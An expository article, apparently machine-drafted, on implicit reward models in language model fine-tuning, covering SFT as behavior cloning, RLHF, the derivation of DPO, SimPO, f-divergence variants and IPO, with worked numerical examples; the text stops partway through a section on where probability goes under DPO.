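# Implicit reward models in imitation learning and direct preference optimization

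## Policies, rewards and the ways language models are fine-tuned

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of documents, then fine-tune it on smaller, selected data so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Some fine-tuning methods train a separate network to produce a reward, a number that measures how good a response is. Other methods compute no reward and use only the probabilities that the model assigns to responses. An implicit reward is one that can be calculated afterwards from those probabilities, without a separate network.

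The idea of an implicit reward model became widely known through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a network trained this way represents both a language model and a reward model. Later work makes a related claim about models trained only to imitate example responses. Both claims depend on describing language models in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act to maximize its reward.

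### The language model as a policy

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" can be one token, or it can be "learn" followed by "-ing". The full set of tokens is the vocabulary. That of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial. Given some text, the last layer of the network outputs one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

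π(v | s) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here, s is the text so far, z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities. The logits therefore contain one number per text that the probabilities do not, which matters when researchers try to read rewards from logits.

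To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A language model fits this definition at two levels, and *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, lists both as standard. At the level of responses, the state is the prompt and the action is the complete response. The episode ends after that one action, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reinforcement learning literature calls this structure a bandit problem. At the level of tokens, the state is the text so far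 and the action is the next token. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the state is "The color of the sky". The action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches its length limit.

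This token-level decision process is unusually simple because its transitions are deterministic and known in advance. When a language model picks a token, the next state is always the old text with that token attached, whereas when a robot pushes an object, where the object will land is uncertain. The process lacks a reward, however. Sun and van der Schaar point out that states, actions and transitions all follow from the nature of text generation, while the reward has to come from data.

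A reward for whole responses can still be used in the token-level process. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the common construction, in which each ordinary token receives zero reward and the end-of-sequence token receives the full reward of the finished response. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones (no discounting), the token rewards add up to the response's reward. However, the construction does not show which tokens made the response good or bad.

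### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that an expert wrote. The expert can be a person or a stronger language model. Training adjusts the model to make the demonstrated responses as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the optimizer minimizes the negative log-probability, summed over the tokens of each response and averaged over the dataset:

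L_SFT = −E[ Σ_t log π(y_t | s_t) ]

where y_t is the token at position t of the demonstration and s_t is the prompt together with all earlier tokens of the response. Pre-training uses the same loss. The main difference, apart from the data, is that SFT usually leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce responses and does not learn to predict questions.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) spells out what this loss asks for at each position: probability one on the token in the demonstration and probability zero on every other token. In any single example a good synonym therefore counts as no better than a typing error. Only across many examples does the model pick up the spread of things that the expert might have written. In the limit of unlimited data, as Zeng and colleagues show, minimizing the SFT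 loss amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the expert's distribution from the model's. For two distributions p and q over responses, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If p splits its probability 90 to 10 between two responses and q splits it 50 to 50, KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.37, while KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.51. SFT puts the expert's distribution first, which heavily penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to something the expert writes.

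Researchers in imitation learning call this procedure behavior cloning. Sun and van der Schaar trace it to ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. In behavior cloning, a model is trained on pairs of states and expert actions to predict the action from the state, as in any classification task. If the state is a text and the action is the next token, the behavior cloning objective is exactly the SFT loss.

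A cloned policy has learned only from states that the expert reached. After a mistake, it may reach a state that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 theorem by Ross and colleagues that, with an error rate of ε per step, the best general bound on the number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. The bound grows only with Tε if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself. How badly this affects language models is unsettled. Zeng and colleagues repeat the quadratic bound, but they also report a recent analysis in which the guarantees for behavior cloning do not get worse with length. That analysis assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

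*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of lessons from fine-tuning, describes a different limit. It holds that imitation can teach a model anything one can demonstrate but nothing that one can only judge, and that it leaves the model unable to grade. The idea of an implicit reward is in tension with this. If one can compute a reward from the probabilities of an imitation-trained model, then those probabilities contain some kind of grade, and whether that grade is any good is an empirical question.

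### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a model, normally one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

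RLHF begins by fitting an explicit reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added output layer, or head, that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. Human labelers look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To connect these choices with rewards, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of one response winning depends on the difference between the two rewards:

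P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Writing y_w for the response that the labeler preferred and y_l for the one that the labeler rejected, training minimizes

L_reward = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

The loss is small when the preferred response has a clearly higher reward and large when the other response does. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response would not change it.

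A group of people can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption even if each of them is consistent. Zeng and colleagues construct a case in which three raters rank three responses in the orders 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Two of the three raters then prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, so any reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons will be a compromise that matches none of the raters exactly.

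With the reward model in hand, developers freeze it and train the language model to score well on it. They do not maximize the reward alone. They maximize the KL-regularized objective:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The prompts x come from a dataset, and the policy π generates the responses y. The reference model π_ref is fixed, and is normally the SFT model from which this training starts. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref, so a smaller β lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained on reward alone might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL divergence here has the policy first, the reverse of the order in SFT, so the penalty is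 large when the policy produces text that the reference model would almost never write.

Algorithms for this problem, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, score them and update the network. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. DPO avoids the sampling and the separate reward model by training the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss derived from the KL-regularized objective.

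### Inferring a reward from behavior

RLHF derives a policy from a reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would make that behavior optimal or nearly so. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish IRL, which tries to recover such a reward, from imitation learning, which tries to reproduce what the expert does.

Lambert uses a thermostat to explain ordinary reinforcement learning. The controller earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and after much trial and error it switches the heater on when the room is colder than 70°F and off when it is not. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about the reward watches the heater for a week and infers that its purpose is to keep the room near 70°F. This is an example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The inferred purpose is more useful than a log of when the heater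 switched on and off, because it lets the visitor guess what a sensible controller would do if somebody installed an air conditioner.

But the same week of observations fits other rewards equally well. Doubling the reward would not change what the heater does. A reward that depends only on the correct switch position and ignores the temperature would also lead to the same behavior, although the visitor's guess about the air conditioner would then have no basis. Even a reward that is always zero fits, because every policy is then optimal. Behavior alone never determines a single reward, so every IRL method has to add assumptions to arrive at one, and different assumptions lead to different answers.

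Anyone who can run a fine-tuned language model and see its full next-token probabilities can compute the exact probability of any response to any prompt, without waiting to observe how the model behaves. If every fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for some reward, can that reward be recovered from these probabilities? And does the recovered reward indicate what the developers trained the model toward?

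A reward can account for a model's behavior perfectly and still differ from the objective that produced that behavior, just as a reward for switch positions accounts for the heater. After RLHF, the extracted reward can be compared with an explicit reward model. After SFT there is no reward model to compare it with, because developers trained the model only to match demonstrations. Current training makes the comparison harder still by combining several objectives. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, applies SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable answers. Some developers in 2026 go on to train ten or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. Even a complete training record for such a model would list several objectives, and an extracted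 reward would have to represent all of them together.

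## How direct preference optimization defines a reward

RLHF fits a reward model and then searches for a policy that scores well on it. In theory, a formula gives the exact optimal policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by inverting this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. They then substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, so that fitting the model to preference comparisons trains the policy directly.

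### The optimal policy for a known reward

Fix a prompt x and suppose that every response y has a known reward r(x, y). The KL divergence in the KL-regularized objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so the reward and the penalty fit under one sum:

maximize over π: Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives an equivalent minimization:

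minimize over π: Σ_y π(y | x) · [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The two terms in the brackets combine into a single logarithm, that of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). This denominator is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but its values add up to some number Z(x), known as the partition function, which need not be 1. Dividing by Z(x) corrects that:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

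In terms of π*, the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical, so the optimal policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work, the oldest from 2007.

According to the formula, the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. If one response has a reward β · log 2 higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are twice as high under the optimal policy as under the reference model. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward changes the odds more.

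The derivation allows π to be any distribution over responses, including ones that a particular neural network cannot represent. It also gives no practical way to generate text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10^51 ten-token sequences alone.

### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

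r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone with access to both models can compute the first term. The second is out of reach, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The implicit reward of a trained policy π is the first term alone:

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

It is positive for responses that are more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative for responses that are less probable. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and that training has changed their probabilities as follows:

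| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.069 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.029 |

We can check that the trained model is optimal for these rewards by putting them back into the formula for π*. The exponential of r̂/β is the ratio again, so the numerators are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. They add up to 1, so Z is 1 and π* equals the trained model.

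Comparing the trained model with other policies confirms this. Its average reward is 0.020 and its KL penalty is 0.020, so its net reward is zero. The reference model has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.020. A policy that always answers B has an average reward of 0.069 and a penalty of 0.120, for a net reward of −0.051. Every other policy also has a net reward below zero.

Response B has both the highest implicit reward and the highest probability under the trained model. C has a higher implicit reward than A, even though the trained model is more likely to write A, because C lost only a quarter of its reference probability while A lost half. An implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a response that the trained model rarely writes can still have a high reward.

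### From the reward to the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. When both responses answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ( r̂(x, y_1) − r̂(x, y_2) )

This cancellation makes DPO practical, because Z(x) was the only quantity nobody could compute. In the example, B's reward is 0.139 higher than A's, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers B to A is about 0.53.

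Training then maximizes the likelihood of the labelers' choices, just as for an explicit reward model:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate head's output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise describe DPO as a Bradley–Terry model whose reward function the policy parameterizes. Computing the loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. According to the survey, standard RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two.

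The method also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first among all the responses and then among those that remain. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The partition function cancels in this model too.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend having the reference model generate pairs of responses, which people then label. But public preference datasets often contain responses from some other model. If the supervised fine-tuned model that generated those responses is available, it serves as the reference. If not, the developer first fine-tunes a model on the preferred responses alone and uses it as the reference, so that the reference is closer to the text in the data.

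The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so at first every implicit reward is zero, every predicted preference probability is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The code in the paper's appendix returns the implicit rewards with the loss, so a developer can track them during training. Its default β is 0.1, although Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization.

A small β requires large changes in probability. Suppose that labelers choose B over A 80% of the time. Matching this requires a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the ratio for B must be 4^10, or about a million, times the ratio for A. At β = 1, a factor of 4 is enough, and the model in the table already matches the labelers exactly. The two sets of probabilities don't determine β, so anyone extracting the reward has to know the value from training or choose one.

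A factor of a million is less extreme for real responses than for this example, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. (Token-level rewards also start from this sum.) If both responses are 200 tokens long, a relative change of about 7% per token is enough to produce this factor. If the preference is unanimous, no finite change is enough. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related training method, reports a result by Azar and colleagues that the implicit reward then tends to infinity and the KL constraint loses its effect.

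### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy. Let u be the gap r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). Because the reference model stays fixed, the gradient of u involves only the policy's log-probabilities. The chain rule gives:

∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ]

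The optimizer steps against this gradient, so the second factor pushes the policy toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The first factor scales this update. It is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response wins. This probability is 0.5 at the start of training. It rises to 0.88 if the implicit reward scores the rejected response 2 higher than the preferred one, and falls to 0.12 if it scores the preferred response 2 higher. The Bradley–Terry loss weights examples in the same way when used to train an explicit reward model.

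Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which omits this weight and just raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarization prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times instead of summarizing. Log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight the optimizer can keep improving its objective by suppressing rejected responses that the model already hardly ever writes.

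In DPO, the weight shrinks as the gap grows, which removes most of this incentive. The weight shrinks slowly when β is small, though. At β = 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 only after the relative probability of its two responses has changed by a factor of about 500 million. The weight also depends only on the gap, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

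### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The implicit reward omits β log Z(x), and Rafailov and colleagues prove that neither the preference data nor the optimal policy depends on this term. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another produces an equivalent reward function.

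The paper's first lemma is that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities. It assumes that preferences follow a Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for two responses, and that the responses being compared share a prompt. The proof uses the same cancellation as above, with f(x) in place of β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that labelers' choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary from prompt to prompt. In their model, multiplying the rewards and the noise on a prompt by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary labels determine a reward gap only relative to the noise on that prompt. A small relative gap might mean that two responses are similar in quality, or that labelers found the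 prompt confusing.

By the second lemma, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective with the same β and reference model. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both Z(x) and each term π_ref · exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factors cancel.

Theorem 1 covers the opposite direction, from rewards to policies. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and β is positive, every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class, where Z(x) is that reward's partition function, gives the reward of this form. For example, if an explicit reward model gives A, B and C the scores 4.931, 5.069 and 4.971, then at β = 0.1, Z is exp(50) and β log Z is 5. Subtracting 5 from each score gives the implicit rewards in the table.

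The theorem means that DPO loses no generality by expressing the reward through a policy. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a policy can express any preferences that an explicit reward model can. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular network can represent the required policy or that training will find it.

Rafailov and colleagues add that each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If a class contained two, for policies π and π′, the rewards would differ by some f(x), and π′ would equal π · exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to 1 over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) must equal 1. This makes f(x) zero, so the two rewards are the same.

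DPO selects the reward whose partition function is 1 on every prompt, which sets the best attainable value of the KL-regularized objective to zero for each prompt. This removes any information about how good the available responses to a prompt are overall. If an explicit reward model scores all responses to one prompt near 8 and all responses to another near −8, the corresponding implicit rewards are near zero for both. Implicit rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but they cannot show which of two prompts received the better response.

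The scale of the reward matters in the KL-regularized objective. Doubling the thermostat's reward did not change its behavior, but doubling the reward in this objective moves the optimal policy further from the reference model. The policy stays the same only if β is doubled too.

### Any two models define a reward

The formula for the implicit reward uses only the probabilities from two models and a constant, not preference data. If both models give every response a probability above zero, the formula produces a finite reward for which the first model is exactly optimal relative to the second. Language models meet this condition because softmax never outputs an exact zero, although some sampling methods set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

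The same holds for models that nobody trained on preferences. A network with random weights has an implicit reward relative to Llama 3 if both use the same vocabulary. If one swapped the labels in every pair of a preference dataset and trained with DPO again, the new model would also be exactly optimal for its implicit reward, even though that reward would tend to favor the responses that people rejected. In each case the reward's existence follows from algebra, so it provides no evidence about what the model learned.

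Some results that might look like findings also follow from the algebra alone. Averaged over the trained model's own responses, the implicit reward equals β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive whenever the two models differ. Averaged over the reference model's responses, it equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is then negative. In the example, these averages are 0.020 and −0.020. If a model's implicit reward is higher on average for its own responses than for the reference model's, this shows only that the two models differ.

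The empirical claim of DPO is that training on comparisons makes this reward match the preferences behind them. Rafailov and colleagues tested the trained policies in a setting with a known true reward. GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, continued film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used the classifier to form all six preference pairs. They then compared several methods over 22 training runs with different settings. DPO reached the highest average classifier score at every distance from the reference model, even compared with PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

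DPO also did well with human preferences. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose the DPO summaries 58% of the time, although the methods used slightly different sampling settings.

These experiments are good evidence that DPO finds policies that do well on the KL-regularized objective, but weaker evidence about the implicit reward, because they evaluate only the policy's outputs. A policy can generate excellent summaries while its log-ratios rank two mediocre summaries incorrectly. A more direct test is reward accuracy, the share of new preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

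### A reward without a reference model

Other training methods keep the idea of an implicit reward but compute it differently. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability of a response's tokens:

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. There is no reference model. The loss is again a Bradley–Terry loss, except that the preferred response has to win by a margin γ:

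L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( r_SimPO(x, y_w) − r_SimPO(x, y_l) − γ ) ]

Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With a positive margin, the output of σ is no longer an ordinary preference probability. For example, if two responses have equal rewards and γ is 1, σ gives each a 27% chance of beating the other.

If A, B and C in the earlier example were single tokens, their SimPO rewards at β = 2 would be about −2.8, −1.0 and −3.8. The order is now B, A, C, the same as the order of their probabilities. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to have this property. In the preference data they used to train a model with DPO, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) likewise presents SimPO as aligning the reward in training with the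 likelihood at generation, which DPO often fails to do.

This mismatch is not an error in DPO, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a function of the reward. A better response that was unlikely under the reference model can therefore stay less likely than a worse one. Average log-probability is also an imperfect guide to what a model will write, because models sample responses according to their total probability.

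Without the division by length, the reward would depend on the total log-probability, which is normally lower for longer responses. Training would then have to inflate the probability of long preferred responses. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their model produced long and repetitive text. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with a baseline, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO scored 15.1% in the same setting. DPO's log-ratio offsets some of the length effect, since a long response has a low log-probability under both models.

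SimPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO on new pairs, but a policy with a more accurate reward did not always write better responses. Raising γ kept improving accuracy, while the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell.

SimPO's loss is also not derived from the KL-regularized objective, and it contains no penalty for moving away from the initial model. Meng and colleagues found that the trained model stayed fairly close to the initial one anyway, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate and varied data, but they acknowledge that the method could in principle degenerate.

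Length normalization can be used with a reference model. One method in Khorasani and colleagues divides DPO's log-ratio by the length of the response. It also adds margins for strong preferences and an estimate of label noise for each prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 21.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Because the method makes several changes at once, the gain can't be credited to length normalization alone. But the comparison does show that SimPO doesn't outperform DPO in every setup.

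### Rewards under other divergences

DPO's logarithm comes from the KL divergence in the objective, and a different penalty leads to a different reward. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work this out for f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · f( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), the divergence in DPO, which this literature calls the reverse KL divergence. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

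At the optimum of the objective with such a penalty, each response satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ(x) − α(x, y)

Here f′ is the derivative of f. The term λ(x) comes from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every response, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference just as β log Z(x) did. The term α(x, y) comes from the requirement that no probability is negative, and it can be nonzero only for responses with probability zero.

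Wang and colleagues therefore require that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Every response then has a positive probability at the optimum, so α is zero and the implicit reward is β f′(π/π_ref). For the reverse KL divergence, f′(u) = log u + 1, so the implicit reward is DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), plus the constant β.

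The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², does not meet this condition. Its optimal policy may assign zero probability to some responses, for which the formula gives only an upper limit on the reward. Later researchers have still used it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a different survey from the one by Xiao and colleagues with the same title, describes the divergence as a more aggressive regularizer that reduces over-optimization.

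The three example responses have the following rewards at β = 0.1 under three of the permitted divergences. The reverse KL rewards omit the constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

| | Reverse KL (DPO) | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| f′(u), up to a constant | log u | log( 2u/(1 + u) ) | −1/u |
| Reward of A (ratio 0.50) | −0.069 | −0.041 | −0.200 |
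| Reward of B (ratio 2.00) | 0.069 | 0.029 | −0.050 |
| Reward of C (ratio 0.75) | −0.029 | −0.015 | −0.133 |
| Predicted chance that B beats A | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.537 |

All three columns rank the responses B, C, A. For any given pair of models, the choice among these divergences changes the size of the reward gaps but not the order of the responses, because the derivative of a convex function never decreases, and it strictly increases if it is invertible.

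The choice of divergence has a larger effect during training. Under the forward KL divergence, the reward −β/u can never rise above zero, and even making B certain would raise its reward by only 0.02. To match labelers who prefer B to A 80% of the time, training would have to push the ratio for A below about 0.07. Under the reverse KL divergence, the reward is limited only because no probability can exceed 1. Since B starts at a probability of 0.30, its reward stays below about 0.12. A response with a reference probability below about one in a million could in principle produce the whole reward gap needed for the 80% preference by becoming more likely.

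Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, with several of these divergences on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They report an alignment accuracy, apparently the share of pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, of 67.2% for the reverse KL divergence and 66.8% for Jensen–Shannon. The forward KL model reached 54.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, although it produced the most varied responses. Under the theory, each of these models is exactly optimal for some reward, including the forward KL model, which hardly learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

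## Where a trained DPO model departs from the derivation

Theorem 1 assumes a policy that can take any form and that matches the true preference probabilities exactly. A DPO run trains a fixed-size network on finitely many preference pairs, and it normally stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. The log-ratio still defines a reward, but that reward can differ noticeably from the one that generated the labels. The size of the difference depends on which of the theorem's conditions the run violated.

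### Near-certain preferences

To match labelers who prefer one response with probability p, the reward gap has to be log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = ( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

The reward gap between the two responses is 4.60 when the preference probability p is 0.99, and infinite when p is 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when p is 1, the optimal policy never writes the rejected response, whatever the value of β. A developer who sets β to 100 to keep the model close to its reference gets the same optimum for that pair as one who sets it to 0.01.

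People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of labelers often does. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labelers will all choose the same one about half the time, and a sample of one labeler is always unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that nearly all preference datasets either use one labeler per pair or publish only the aggregated choice. The recorded preference probability is therefore 1 for most training pairs.

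The same labels would also push an explicit reward model toward infinite reward gaps. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and its gaps stay finite. The reinforcement learning stage then applies the KL penalty to a finite reward, and β works as intended. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is an important reason RLHF produces well-regularized policies, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model. Stopping DPO training early can partly replace the lost underfitting.

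"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" bases its remedy on a more general objective. The policy maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus β times the KL penalty, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from the fixed distribution μ that supplied the responses in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit and is very steep near 1, so raising a win probability from 0.98 to 0.99 increases Ψ about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67.

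Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response is then its average chance of beating a response drawn from μ. Since this lies between 0 and 1, no reward gap can be larger than 1. For a dataset of pairs, the objective leads to a squared loss:

L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ], with h = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The implicit reward gap is βh, so the IPO loss pulls the gap of every pair toward 1/2 and penalizes any overshoot. Suppose again that β is 0.1, that labelers choose B over A 80% of the time, and that the data contain no other responses. Labels favoring B pull the log-ratio difference of B over A toward 5, labels favoring A pull it toward −5, and the loss is smallest at 3. This changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 20, compared with about a million under DPO. With unanimous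 labels, the factor under IPO is about 150.

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a problem with three possible actions and no prompt. The data contained one comparison for each pair of actions, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

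IPO also changes the meaning of the log-ratio, which, when multiplied by β, estimates a response's win rate instead of its Bradley–Terry score. That win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this dependence on the sampling distribution for both IPO and DPO. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO exaggerates weak preferences and mutes strong ones because it sets the same target for every pair. If each pair has a single label, IPO targets the same reward gap for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one.

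Another objection to IPO also applies to DPO. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the IPO loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities close to its reference value, but doesn't keep either probability close to its own reference value. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that if the data cover only two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

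### Where the probability goes

The three-response example from the previous section shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose that the data compare only A and B. Both of the trained models below have the same reward gap between B and A at β = 0.1, and therefore the same DPO loss:

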